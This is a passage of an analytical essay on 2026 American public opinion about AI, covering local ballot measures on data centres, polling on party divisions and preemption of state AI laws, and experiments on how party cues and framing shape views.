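*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of the 41 local contests on 3 November that the election website Ballotpedia tracked. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans (most of them in Ohio), three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two advisory votes in Illinois. The other five set rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres. Seven were advisory questions, four were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, one concerned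 a site in Nevada, and one concerned a village's terms for negotiating with a developer.

Six contests earlier in the year had gone the same way. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts. In Monterey Park, California, a ban passed by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). By mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 measures had gone this way (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

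*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) uses a wider definition and also reports 46 of 47, but for 3 November alone. In the median contest, the side favouring restrictions got about 77% of the vote. The table shows that side's average share by type of measure.

| Type of measure | Contests | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
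| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| A bond requirement for developers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where the company Applied Digital was already building a data centre. Voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a rule that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large project. According to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, the rule also covered other large developments and would not have affected the existing data centre. The mayor argued that the rule would cost too much for such a small city. The result is therefore weak evidence that Harwood's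 voters like data centres.

Opponents lost again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The ballot had two measures, for $50 billion and $5 billion, so both evidently passed, which makes the total for the year 46 of 49. The vote was on financing, and construction had begun months earlier. Hollis, Maine, votes on a moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a partial ban on 15 December.

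Construction had already started in both towns where opponents lost. Self-interest could explain these losses, because residents gain less from voting no if they expect to live near the data centre anyway. But two towns are too few to show this, and neither ballot offered a ban.

### National opinion and party

Exit polls show what voters thought in places that had no measure on the ballot. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of midterm voters opposed a data centre in their community (87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans), according to Lundry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that majorities were opposed in cities, suburbs and rural areas, and in every state with a closely fought Senate race. Most Republicans who opposed data centres still voted for Republican candidates.

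The 25-point gap between the parties may be fairly new. A POLITICO poll in July found that attitudes had become more negative and more divided by party over the previous six months (Long and Blaeser, 2026, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*). Yet Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes. The two findings are compatible, because an entirely Republican town would still pass a ban if 62% of its voters opposed data centres.

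### How petitions select the towns

Most of the local votes took place in towns where opponents had already organised, so these towns are not a random sample. In *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, Byrne (2026) counted 38 measures for the year as of September, 31 of which (82%) had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. In Trenton, Ohio, for instance, a local resistance group collected the signatures for a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts (The Statehouse News Bureau, *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

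The number of signatures can be very large for a small town. Wilmington's campaigners needed 1,122, which was 35% of the number who voted in the last election for governor. They handed in 1,529, or about 48%, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. With that much support before the vote, their landslide win is not surprising. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, so the town never voted and doesn't appear in the totals.

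Supporters of data centres rarely force a vote on them. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, 40% of adults said they would consider signing a petition against a local data centre, while fewer than one in ten said they would take any action to support one.

Selection probably matters less than these figures suggest, because opposition is also widespread where nobody organised a petition. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The 76% in the exit poll is also almost the same as the 77% in the median local vote. If opposition averaged 76% across towns, with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), more than 99% of towns would have a majority against data centres, so nearly every vote would go against them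 even in towns chosen at random.

However, people can oppose a data centre without voting for a legal ban. During a local campaign, voters usually hear about the tax revenue their town would lose, which isn't mentioned in an exit poll. Clarksville's opponents got their measures onto the ballot by petition, but they lost.

### Three explanations

People might vote against a data centre to protect their own bills and property, to protest against AI and technology companies, or because they dislike any large construction project. *The Infrastructure Divide* describes research on the subject as still limited, but the three explanations predict different patterns.

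| | Self-interest | Dislike of AI | Dislike of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the site | Opposition falls quickly | Little difference | Opposition falls quickly |
| Expected rise in bills | More opposition | Little difference | Little difference |
| Negative view of AI | Little difference | More opposition | Little difference |
| A warehouse with the same local costs | Similar opposition | Less opposition | Similar opposition |

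### Distance

Voters are more likely to oppose data centres when asked about sites closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town, according to Lundry. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* similarly shows that support was highest for data centres in the country as a whole, lower for those in the respondent's community, and lowest for those on property near the respondent's home.

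Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points when the question moved from the whole country to New Jersey, and by another 13, to 65, when it moved to the voter's own town. If the voters who opposed data centres nationally also opposed them locally, self-interest or a dislike of nearby construction would explain these 25 points. The other 40 need another explanation, although some of those voters may have been worried about electricity prices across the country.

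A CNBC poll in October, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found the same pattern among people who are relatively friendly to AI. Nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. Dislike of AI can't easily explain why people who want AI development to continue would object to a data centre nearby.

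These surveys ask everybody to imagine a nearby data centre. A better test would compare people who have one planned next door with people who don't. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre and over 70% oppose having one built near them. Even if everyone within five miles is opposed, so are more than half of the people further away (32 of the remaining 62 percentage points). So most opponents may not be reacting to a data centre they have lived beside.

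Researchers could use precinct results from a town that voted on a specific data centre to check whether opposition was higher closer to the site. People in the same town have the same council and mostly the same electricity supplier, so if opposition fell steeply with distance, that would point to concerns about noise, traffic or property values.

### Electricity prices

Voters' most common worry about data centres is higher bills. In a survey by the polling company TrueDot, 23% named them as their main concern, compared with 15% who named harms from AI. OpenAI paid for that survey and has an interest in showing that voters' main complaint isn't AI. But in a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Lundry concludes that data centres were the part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against.

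Another survey gives reason to doubt that bills are the main cause. In November 2025, the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). The estimated effect of prices fell by about half after accounting for people's other expectations, and expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

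"Quality of life" is a vague term, though. It can cover noise and traffic, which are part of a person's self-interest, but someone who already dislikes data centres for other reasons will probably also say that one would make life worse. A strong correlation between expecting a worse quality of life and opposing data centres therefore doesn't show which came first.

Electricity bills are also a weaker reason to block a local site than people might think. If the developer moves to the next county and connects to the same grid, residents may pay much the same for electricity and lose the tax revenue. A voter who understood this and cared only about money might prefer to host the data centre. Noise and loss of farmland are better reasons for a local ban, because a ban would prevent both locally. Voters may not reason this far, so they could still support a ban in the mistaken belief that it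 would protect their bills.

### Attitudes to AI

The best evidence that people are also judging AI comes from the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), published by the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia. Researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People judged the warehouse, power plant and landfill by the advantages and disadvantages of the facility itself, but treated the data centre as a question about the whole AI industry. Local costs could still matter a great deal.

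Focus groups gave similar evidence. In a discussion reported by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said he had heard people call data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the sites would expand surveillance. Reminding them that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix persuaded few, because those services already worked well enough. In the same discussion, Persily warned against dismissing objections to bills, water use and environmental damage as irrational, but argued that wider anxiety about AI influences how people see the buildings. His reading seems the most plausible, because someone who distrusts a technology company has less reason to believe its promises about noise and water.

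Dislike of AI explains changes over time less well. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points to 61%, while views of AI's effect on the country stayed the same, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. If those views are a good measure of dislike of AI, growing dislike can't have caused the rise. Dislike of AI could still explain much of the earlier opposition, and news about data centres may have given people who already disliked AI something specific to oppose.

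The party gap is hard to explain by self-interest, since Democrats don't obviously have more to lose from a nearby data centre than Republicans. It more likely comes from their attitudes to AI, the environment and President Trump, whose administration promotes data centres.

### Other large projects

The public used to see data centres as ordinary industrial projects. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that in Ansolabehere's survey, about 40% supported a data centre in their area and 32% opposed one. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centres scored 0.51, below warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). Ansolabehere concluded that people judged data centres much as they judged other big projects.

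By September 2026, that description no longer fit. A new survey found data centres to be the least popular of ten possible developments. Support was 58% for housing, 47% for a solar farm and 35% for a power plant or other electrical infrastructure, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026). About half of respondents would rather leave nearby land empty than have a data centre on it, even if the land had no other viable use. A general dislike of construction can't explain why data centres were so much less popular than solar farms, which also take up a lot of land. Self-interest could explain part of the difference, because solar farms are quieter and use less water.

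The ballots provide a rougher comparison. In the 38 contests whose wording mentioned data centres, the side that favoured restrictions averaged 76%. In the nine that didn't, it averaged 64%, or about 69% without Harwood. In Grove City, Ohio, a measure requiring a public vote on very large developments of any kind passed with only 55%. Voters may object more to data centres than to construction in general, but the measures also differed in legal effect and location. Votes on warehouses or wind farms in the same towns would make a fairer comparison.

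An experiment could separate self-interest from dislike of AI better than any of this evidence. Researchers could describe the same building to everyone, but randomly tell people that it will train AI models, store hospital records or hold parcels. They could also independently vary its distance from the respondent's home and its effect on their monthly bill. If the building's purpose made no difference, dislike of AI would not be the reason for opposing it. Self-interest would not explain the opposition if people objected just as much to an AI data centre 500 miles away that had no effect on their bills.

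None of the three explanations covers resentment at being left out of the decision. In Harwood, the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to Michael Swartz, a local software developer interviewed in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Wilmington's voters overturned their council's four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. They may have feared another developer would come, but they may also have wanted to overrule the council. Such resentment doesn't always win votes, since the measure Harwood rejected would have guaranteed residents a public hearing on the next big project.

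## How to test for party influence

Self-interest doesn't easily explain why Democrats oppose local data centres more than Republicans do. Democrats may be following their party's leaders or may have formed that opinion independently.

### How a party cue works

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account of how leaders change voters' opinions. A voter must first pay enough attention to hear and understand a message, and then accepts or resists it. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their values or loyalties, but only if they notice the conflict, which is easier when they recognise the source. A Democrat may find it sensible to argue that 50 different state AI laws would hurt small firms, then reject the argument on learning that it comes from the Trump White House.

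Some people drop out at each step between hearing an argument and changing their minds because of who backs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of Republicans hear an argument for blocking state AI laws, three-quarters of them realise it is the president's position, and half of those change their minds because of it. The cue has then changed the opinions of 15% of Republicans (0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5), even though it persuaded half of those who recognised it.

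Zaller's account also predicts whose opinions will change. When leaders of both parties agree, the most attentive voters in both parties should move in the same direction. When leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans should move apart, while people who ignore politics hardly change. If party cues caused the gap on AI, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. This pattern would not prove that party cues caused the gap, because these people are also more likely to have picked a party that matches their values.

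### Why a gap between the parties proves little

A woman who distrusts big business may have become a Democrat in 2008 for that reason and may distrust AI companies today for the same reason, without any politician telling her what to think about AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were keener than other voters on moderating what AI systems produce. The paper interprets this as a sign that party leaders had shaped their supporters' views, because the leaders said similar things. But we would see the same pattern if leaders had followed their supporters, or if both had started from the same values.

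Party gaps can reflect differences in education and jobs rather than politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for education, and it reversed after they also controlled for occupation and industry. Democrats were more likely to have the kinds of jobs where people use AI.

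Other gaps reflect who is in power. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Republicans were probably more likely than Democrats to trust the United States because their own party had just taken over the government, not because they thought American regulators were especially good at AI.

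Statistical controls help, but they can't show conclusively whether party influences opinion. In the University of Massachusetts poll by Eichen and colleagues, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, but party made no significant difference after controlling for other characteristics. As in studies of self-interest, controls such as ideology can hide part of the effect.

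### Assigning the party's position at random

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly varying what people read about their party's position. Everyone reads about the same AI bill. One group learns that their party's leaders support it, another that they oppose it, and a third reads nothing about parties. The three groups have the same values on average, so only the party information can explain a difference in their support for the bill.

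Researchers testing for party influence usually have to invent a party position, but on preemption they could use real ones. They could tell some Republicans that President Trump wants to block state AI laws and others that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposes him on this. As with news about job threats, a small effect could simply mean that many people already knew the president's position.

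Nobody seems to have published such a test on an AI law in 2025 or 2026. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* randomly assigned people to reflect on different parts of their identity, then asked them to divide $100 between four organisations and give their views on policy. It ended on 1 November 2026 and hasn't reported results. It varies which part of their identity people reflect on, rather than what they are told their party wants.

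Some polls name a politician without a comparison group. In December 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that the bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress. By 71% to 14%, they wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. We can't tell how much Trump's name contributed to this result, because every Democrat in the poll heard it.

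The closest published experiments are about preemption but not AI. *Concede or Resist?* reports two experiments with more than 1,000 American local officials, whose decisions state governments can override. The officials were substantially more opposed to preemption when the other party controlled the state government, and more supportive when their own party did. These officials know what preemption is and lose power because of it. Voters have less reason to hold a firm view, so party may influence them even more, provided they hear which party is behind the bill.

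### Information and lobbying

We have to use experiments on other issues to estimate effect sizes. John Bullock's two experiments in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) varied which party backed a health care proposal and what the proposal would do. Party cues mattered, but the content of the policy affected people's opinions at least as much. Bullock also found no sign that cues stopped people from thinking about the policy.

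His finding applies to people who have been told what a policy does, and few voters know what AI bills do. It suggests that a poll that explains a safety test in two sentences will find a smaller party gap than would appear among voters who know only which party proposed the test. It is less certain that information weakens the influence of party cues. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, describe the results of earlier tests of that idea as mixed.

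*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) tested whether people still follow their party after learning that lobbyists influenced its position. In three experiments in 2018 and 2019, about 5,000 Americans who identified with a party or leaned towards one read about a plan to privatise air traffic control or to change state taxes. Some also read that their party supported the plan, and some of these read that groups which stood to gain had lobbied the party's legislators or donated to them.

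The party's endorsement raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. When people also read about the lobbying, the effect fell by roughly half. Yet in the experiment that asked about the policy's consequences, people who read about the lobbying expected almost the same benefits as those who read only the endorsement. They seem to have objected more to how the party reached its position than to the policy itself.

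The result didn't hold up in a fourth experiment, in 2020, where the endorsement raised support by 12 points without the lobbying story and by 10 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance. When Robison combined all four experiments, the endorsement raised support by 8 points without the story and by 4 points with it.

This may matter for AI because the main Republican cue, that states should not regulate AI, has been accompanied by stories about lobbying from the start. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) presented President Trump's order against state AI laws as support for industry lobbyists. Toscano and Stone (2026) pointed out in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that David Sacks, one of the two officials told to draft a national framework, was an AI investor. In Robison's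 third experiment, hearing that companies had influenced the party reduced the effect of the party's cue by 12 points among Republicans. The reduction among Democrats was 4 points and not statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to think that Republicans overlook business influence on their party.

Reading about pressure from labour unions, which Democrats generally trust, also weakened the Democratic cue. A Democratic leader's cue on AI could weaken in the same way if voters heard that the leader's bill matched the demands of groups that lobby for AI safety.

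All these effects are probably larger than those of real political news, because everyone in an experiment reads the cue. Under the invented numbers above, only 30% of Republicans hear the argument and know whose it is (0.4 × 0.75). An 8-point effect on them would raise the Republican average by 2.4 points, which most polls could not detect. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested cues as they appear in a sample of 70 real news articles. Most people barely changed their policy views, according to *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of the study.

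### Beliefs that parties could use

Parties may influence voters more easily when voters already hold beliefs that suit the party's message. Borwein and colleagues' *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly in 2026, looks for such beliefs among 6,056 Americans and Canadians surveyed in November 2023. Respondents said how they thought AI would affect jobs, wages, prices and product quality. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and found four groups.

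Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and Substituters think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt the promised effects will happen, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. According to *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026), Substituters are significantly more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Complementers favour measures that help workers adapt. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* gives the examples of retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

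Substituters' preferences don't fully match either American party's, since the left usually proposes taxes on business and the right usually proposes limits on immigration. A politician from either party could offer them half of what they want. Skeptics and Uncertains have weaker expectations about AI, so in principle a party should be able to persuade them more easily, but they may also pay less attention to what the party says.

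Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines in 2023. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) explains this partly by voters' tendency to adopt the viewpoint of their chosen leaders. A survey taken at one time can't show that voters followed their leaders, but its date rules out some versions of the explanation. For example, arguments over preemption in 2025 can't have caused a division that existed two years earlier.

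*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in what they expected AI to do to firms, consumers and workers. If voters simply copied politicians, their beliefs would presumably be more similar, although few people look to local politicians for an opinion on AI.

### What divides legislators

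Party leaders have to disagree before voters can split by following them. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this disagreement develops in American state legislatures. They emailed all 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered.

Republicans and Democrats agreed on general aims. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something that would not be too hard to address. The parties differed over methods, as 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

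The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between them has a margin of error of around 18 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is therefore probably real. But the survey could have missed a gap of 10 or 15 points on the questions where the parties seemed to agree.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four laws and identified four possible triggers of partisan division: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

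In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Some legislators denied that such bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised transparency, and the bill passed unanimously after an amendment removed the requirement to prove that the software was free from bias.

Party support can vary with the policy tool, as it did in Illinois. A 2019 state law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. A 2021 amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race of applicants and hires. The amendment included no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

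In 2021, Colorado passed a law on insurers' use of AI in a party-line vote. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce had argued against it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had argued for it. No academics had testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. Several Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

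The comparison can't show that the academics caused the difference, because the two bills also covered different subjects and affected different businesses. All four laws in the study passed, so it leaves out bills that failed because of partisan conflict. But the triggers suggest which AI policies are most likely to divide voters later. Testing new models for dangerous abilities is a fairly new problem without an established party position, whereas a tax on automation or a limit on data centres raises old arguments about business, taxes and the environment.

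### From the 99 to 1 vote to the midterms

The moratorium on state AI laws passed the House on 22 May 2025. A later version let states regulate AI if they gave up certain federal money. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the removal a clear rejection.

The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. By November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to a defence bill. After that failed too, Trump signed an order in December telling his administration to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold funds from them.

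Some Republicans resisted. DeSantis tried to pass an AI "bill of rights" in Florida, and the administration told Republicans in Utah that it opposed their AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation was best.

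The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, polled Americans twice in 2025. In June, they opposed the moratorium by three to one, with opposition in both parties (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025)). In November, 57% opposed adding preemption to the defence bill and 19% supported it, the same ratio (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*). The questions were about different bills, but there is no sign that the White House was persuading people. However, only 43% of Trump voters were opposed. Some may have been following the president, while others may have had no opinion.

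Democrats have not had a clear line to follow either. After the midterms, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) described progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly Democrats who want milder versions of the same policies, and others who would start with disclosure rules or independent audits. One party insider said, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Voters seemed unsure as well. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a poll with Republicans slightly ahead on handling AI, while Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead in the House vote.

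### Where voters have divided

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. The table combines results from earlier polls and two others from 2026. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a poll on government review of advanced models, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* covers a survey of workers about their own jobs.

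| Question (US) | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Want government to review the most advanced models before wide release | June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI (workers) | 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
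| Support stricter government regulation of AI | October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | Spring 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | November 2026 | 87% | 62% | 25 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats is smallest on feelings about AI and on safety as a goal, and largest when the question names Trump. Even then, *Trump and AI* reports that 42% of Republicans were not sure what they thought of his AI policy. On all the questions about safety and regulation, most Republicans gave the same answer as most Democrats.

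Trade-offs involving China may divide people more. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries was acceptable, and Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Mentioning China turns a question about AI into one about foreign policy, on which the parties already have positions.

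To find out whether the parties are moving apart, we need to compare answers to the same question over time. Pew's surveys show the parties converging on concern about AI. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. By June 2025, Republicans had fallen to 50% and Democrats had risen to 51%. If these trends have continued, Democrats are now clearly more worried than Republicans, but that is a guess.

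Two other series show a new gap between the parties. Bloom and Makridis found that, until the end of 2025, Republican and Democratic workers did not differ significantly in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. By early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points, which differences in education and occupation didn't explain. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties had about the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable.

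There is less evidence of a growing gap on regulation itself. Change Research asked similar questions about stricter rules in March 2025 and April 2026, and Republicans were less keen than Democrats both times. In 2025, a majority of voters in each party wanted stricter rules. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have slipped, but the 2026 question also mentioned losing the lead to China, which could explain the difference.

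### Did leaders or voters move first?

Whether voters or parties take a position first seems to differ between questions. Democrats' concern about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. For much of that time, legislators from both parties were working together on AI, so Democratic voters were probably not copying a party line.

Republicans probably responded to their leaders on some questions. Their concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, and their opinion of AI companies improved after 2024, as Trump returned to office and promoted the industry. But they may also have felt better about the country in general because their party was in power. Surveys two years apart can't separate these explanations. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people a few questions before and after a presidential speech on AI.

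Republican leaders came to support federal preemption of state AI laws, but most of their voters do not seem to have followed. President Trump has asked for preemption repeatedly since 2025, and a majority of Republicans still want stricter regulation of AI. Someone can consistently want strict federal rules and no state rules. But Trump's order came before any strict federal rules existed, so a Republican who wanted AI regulated would have had good reason not to follow him.

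## How to test for the influence of media and campaign messages

Voters hear about AI mostly from news reports, videos and advertisements, many of which mention no party. These messages could be one reason so many Americans want regulation, but people may also seek out messages that match what they already think.

### Three things a message can change

A message can change what people believe about AI, which of their beliefs they use to judge a policy, or how important they think the issue is. Suppose a woman thinks AI will be bad for jobs (−4) and good for medicine (+5). If she gives both equal weight, her overall view is slightly positive (0.5 × −4 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5). News of layoffs might lower her jobs score to −6 and her overall view to −0.5. An article might instead influence her through framing, which changes the weights without changing her beliefs. If it got her thinking about jobs,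 the weight she gives them might rise to 0.7, and her overall view would fall to −1.3 (0.7 × −4 + 0.3 × 5).

A message could also make a voter care more about the issue without changing her view of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that hardly anyone searched the internet for "AI regulation" during two years of prominent warnings about human extinction. Searches rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The news probably drew attention to regulation, but search data can't show what the searchers thought of it.

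### How the news covers AI

Studies of news coverage have not found the press consistently hostile to AI. Chuan and colleagues found that five American newspapers discussed AI's benefits more than its risks between 2008 and 2019. Nguyen and Hekman analysed thousands of stories from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and found that risks such as disinformation and surveillance became more prominent between 2010 and 2021. According to Roe and Perkins, British headlines in early 2023 alternated between AI's great promise and its impending danger. Xian and colleagues found that most articles about generative AI were neutral or positive.

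Concern about AI rose in the United States during some of these years, so negative coverage is not an obvious explanation for the rise. Such coverage may still have contributed if people pay more attention to bad news. These studies end too early to cover the arguments over preemption and data centres.

We can't measure the influence of news by comparing the audiences of different outlets, because people choose what they read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of technology enthusiasts and 60% of other people want strict AI rules, and that nothing they read affects this. If 200 enthusiasts and 100 other people read a technology website, while 100 enthusiasts and 600 others don't, then 40% of readers want strict rules, compared with 56% of non-readers. The website would seem to lower support by 16 points, when the gap exists only because enthusiasts are more likely to read it.

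Controlling for age, education and party would remove only part of this gap. Researchers could instead pay a random half of an outlet's audience to switch to another one for a month. A cheaper and more common method is to show different texts to randomly chosen groups of survey respondents.

### Three speeches by an invented politician

Battiston and colleagues used this method in their autumn 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three short speeches by an unnamed politician with no party, and a comparison group read nothing. In the optimistic speech, the politician said that AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote it. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted that jobs and wages would fall while "tech tycoons" profited, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined both predictions and both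 promises.

In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points. The † marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

| Response | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
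| Mention job losses when giving their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8† |

The optimistic speech's effect on demand for intervention is the least certain of the three. It is statistically significant only after adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

The pessimistic speech changed people's reasons more than their conclusions, as we would expect from framing. It did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. However, Battiston and colleagues asked about AI's effect on overall employment only before the speeches, so some people may also have changed their beliefs about that.

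The speeches mostly influenced people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic speech reduced support for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic about AI and jobs. After the pessimistic speech, mainly optimists became more likely to mention job losses. Zaller's account predicts that people will resist messages that conflict with their loyalties, but these speeches weren't identifiable with any party. Pessimists also had less room to become more worried.

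### Effects on specific policies

Respondents could choose any number of policies from a list of nine. All three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. Among respondents who said they had paid attention, support for the constraints rose by 2.4 points after the optimistic speech, 2.5 after the pessimistic one and 4.8 after the balanced one. The optimistic and balanced speeches also raised support for innovation tax credits, by 3.3 and 3.6 points. Readers of the optimistic and pessimistic speeches differed most clearly on a robot tax, with support about four points higher in the pessimistic group.

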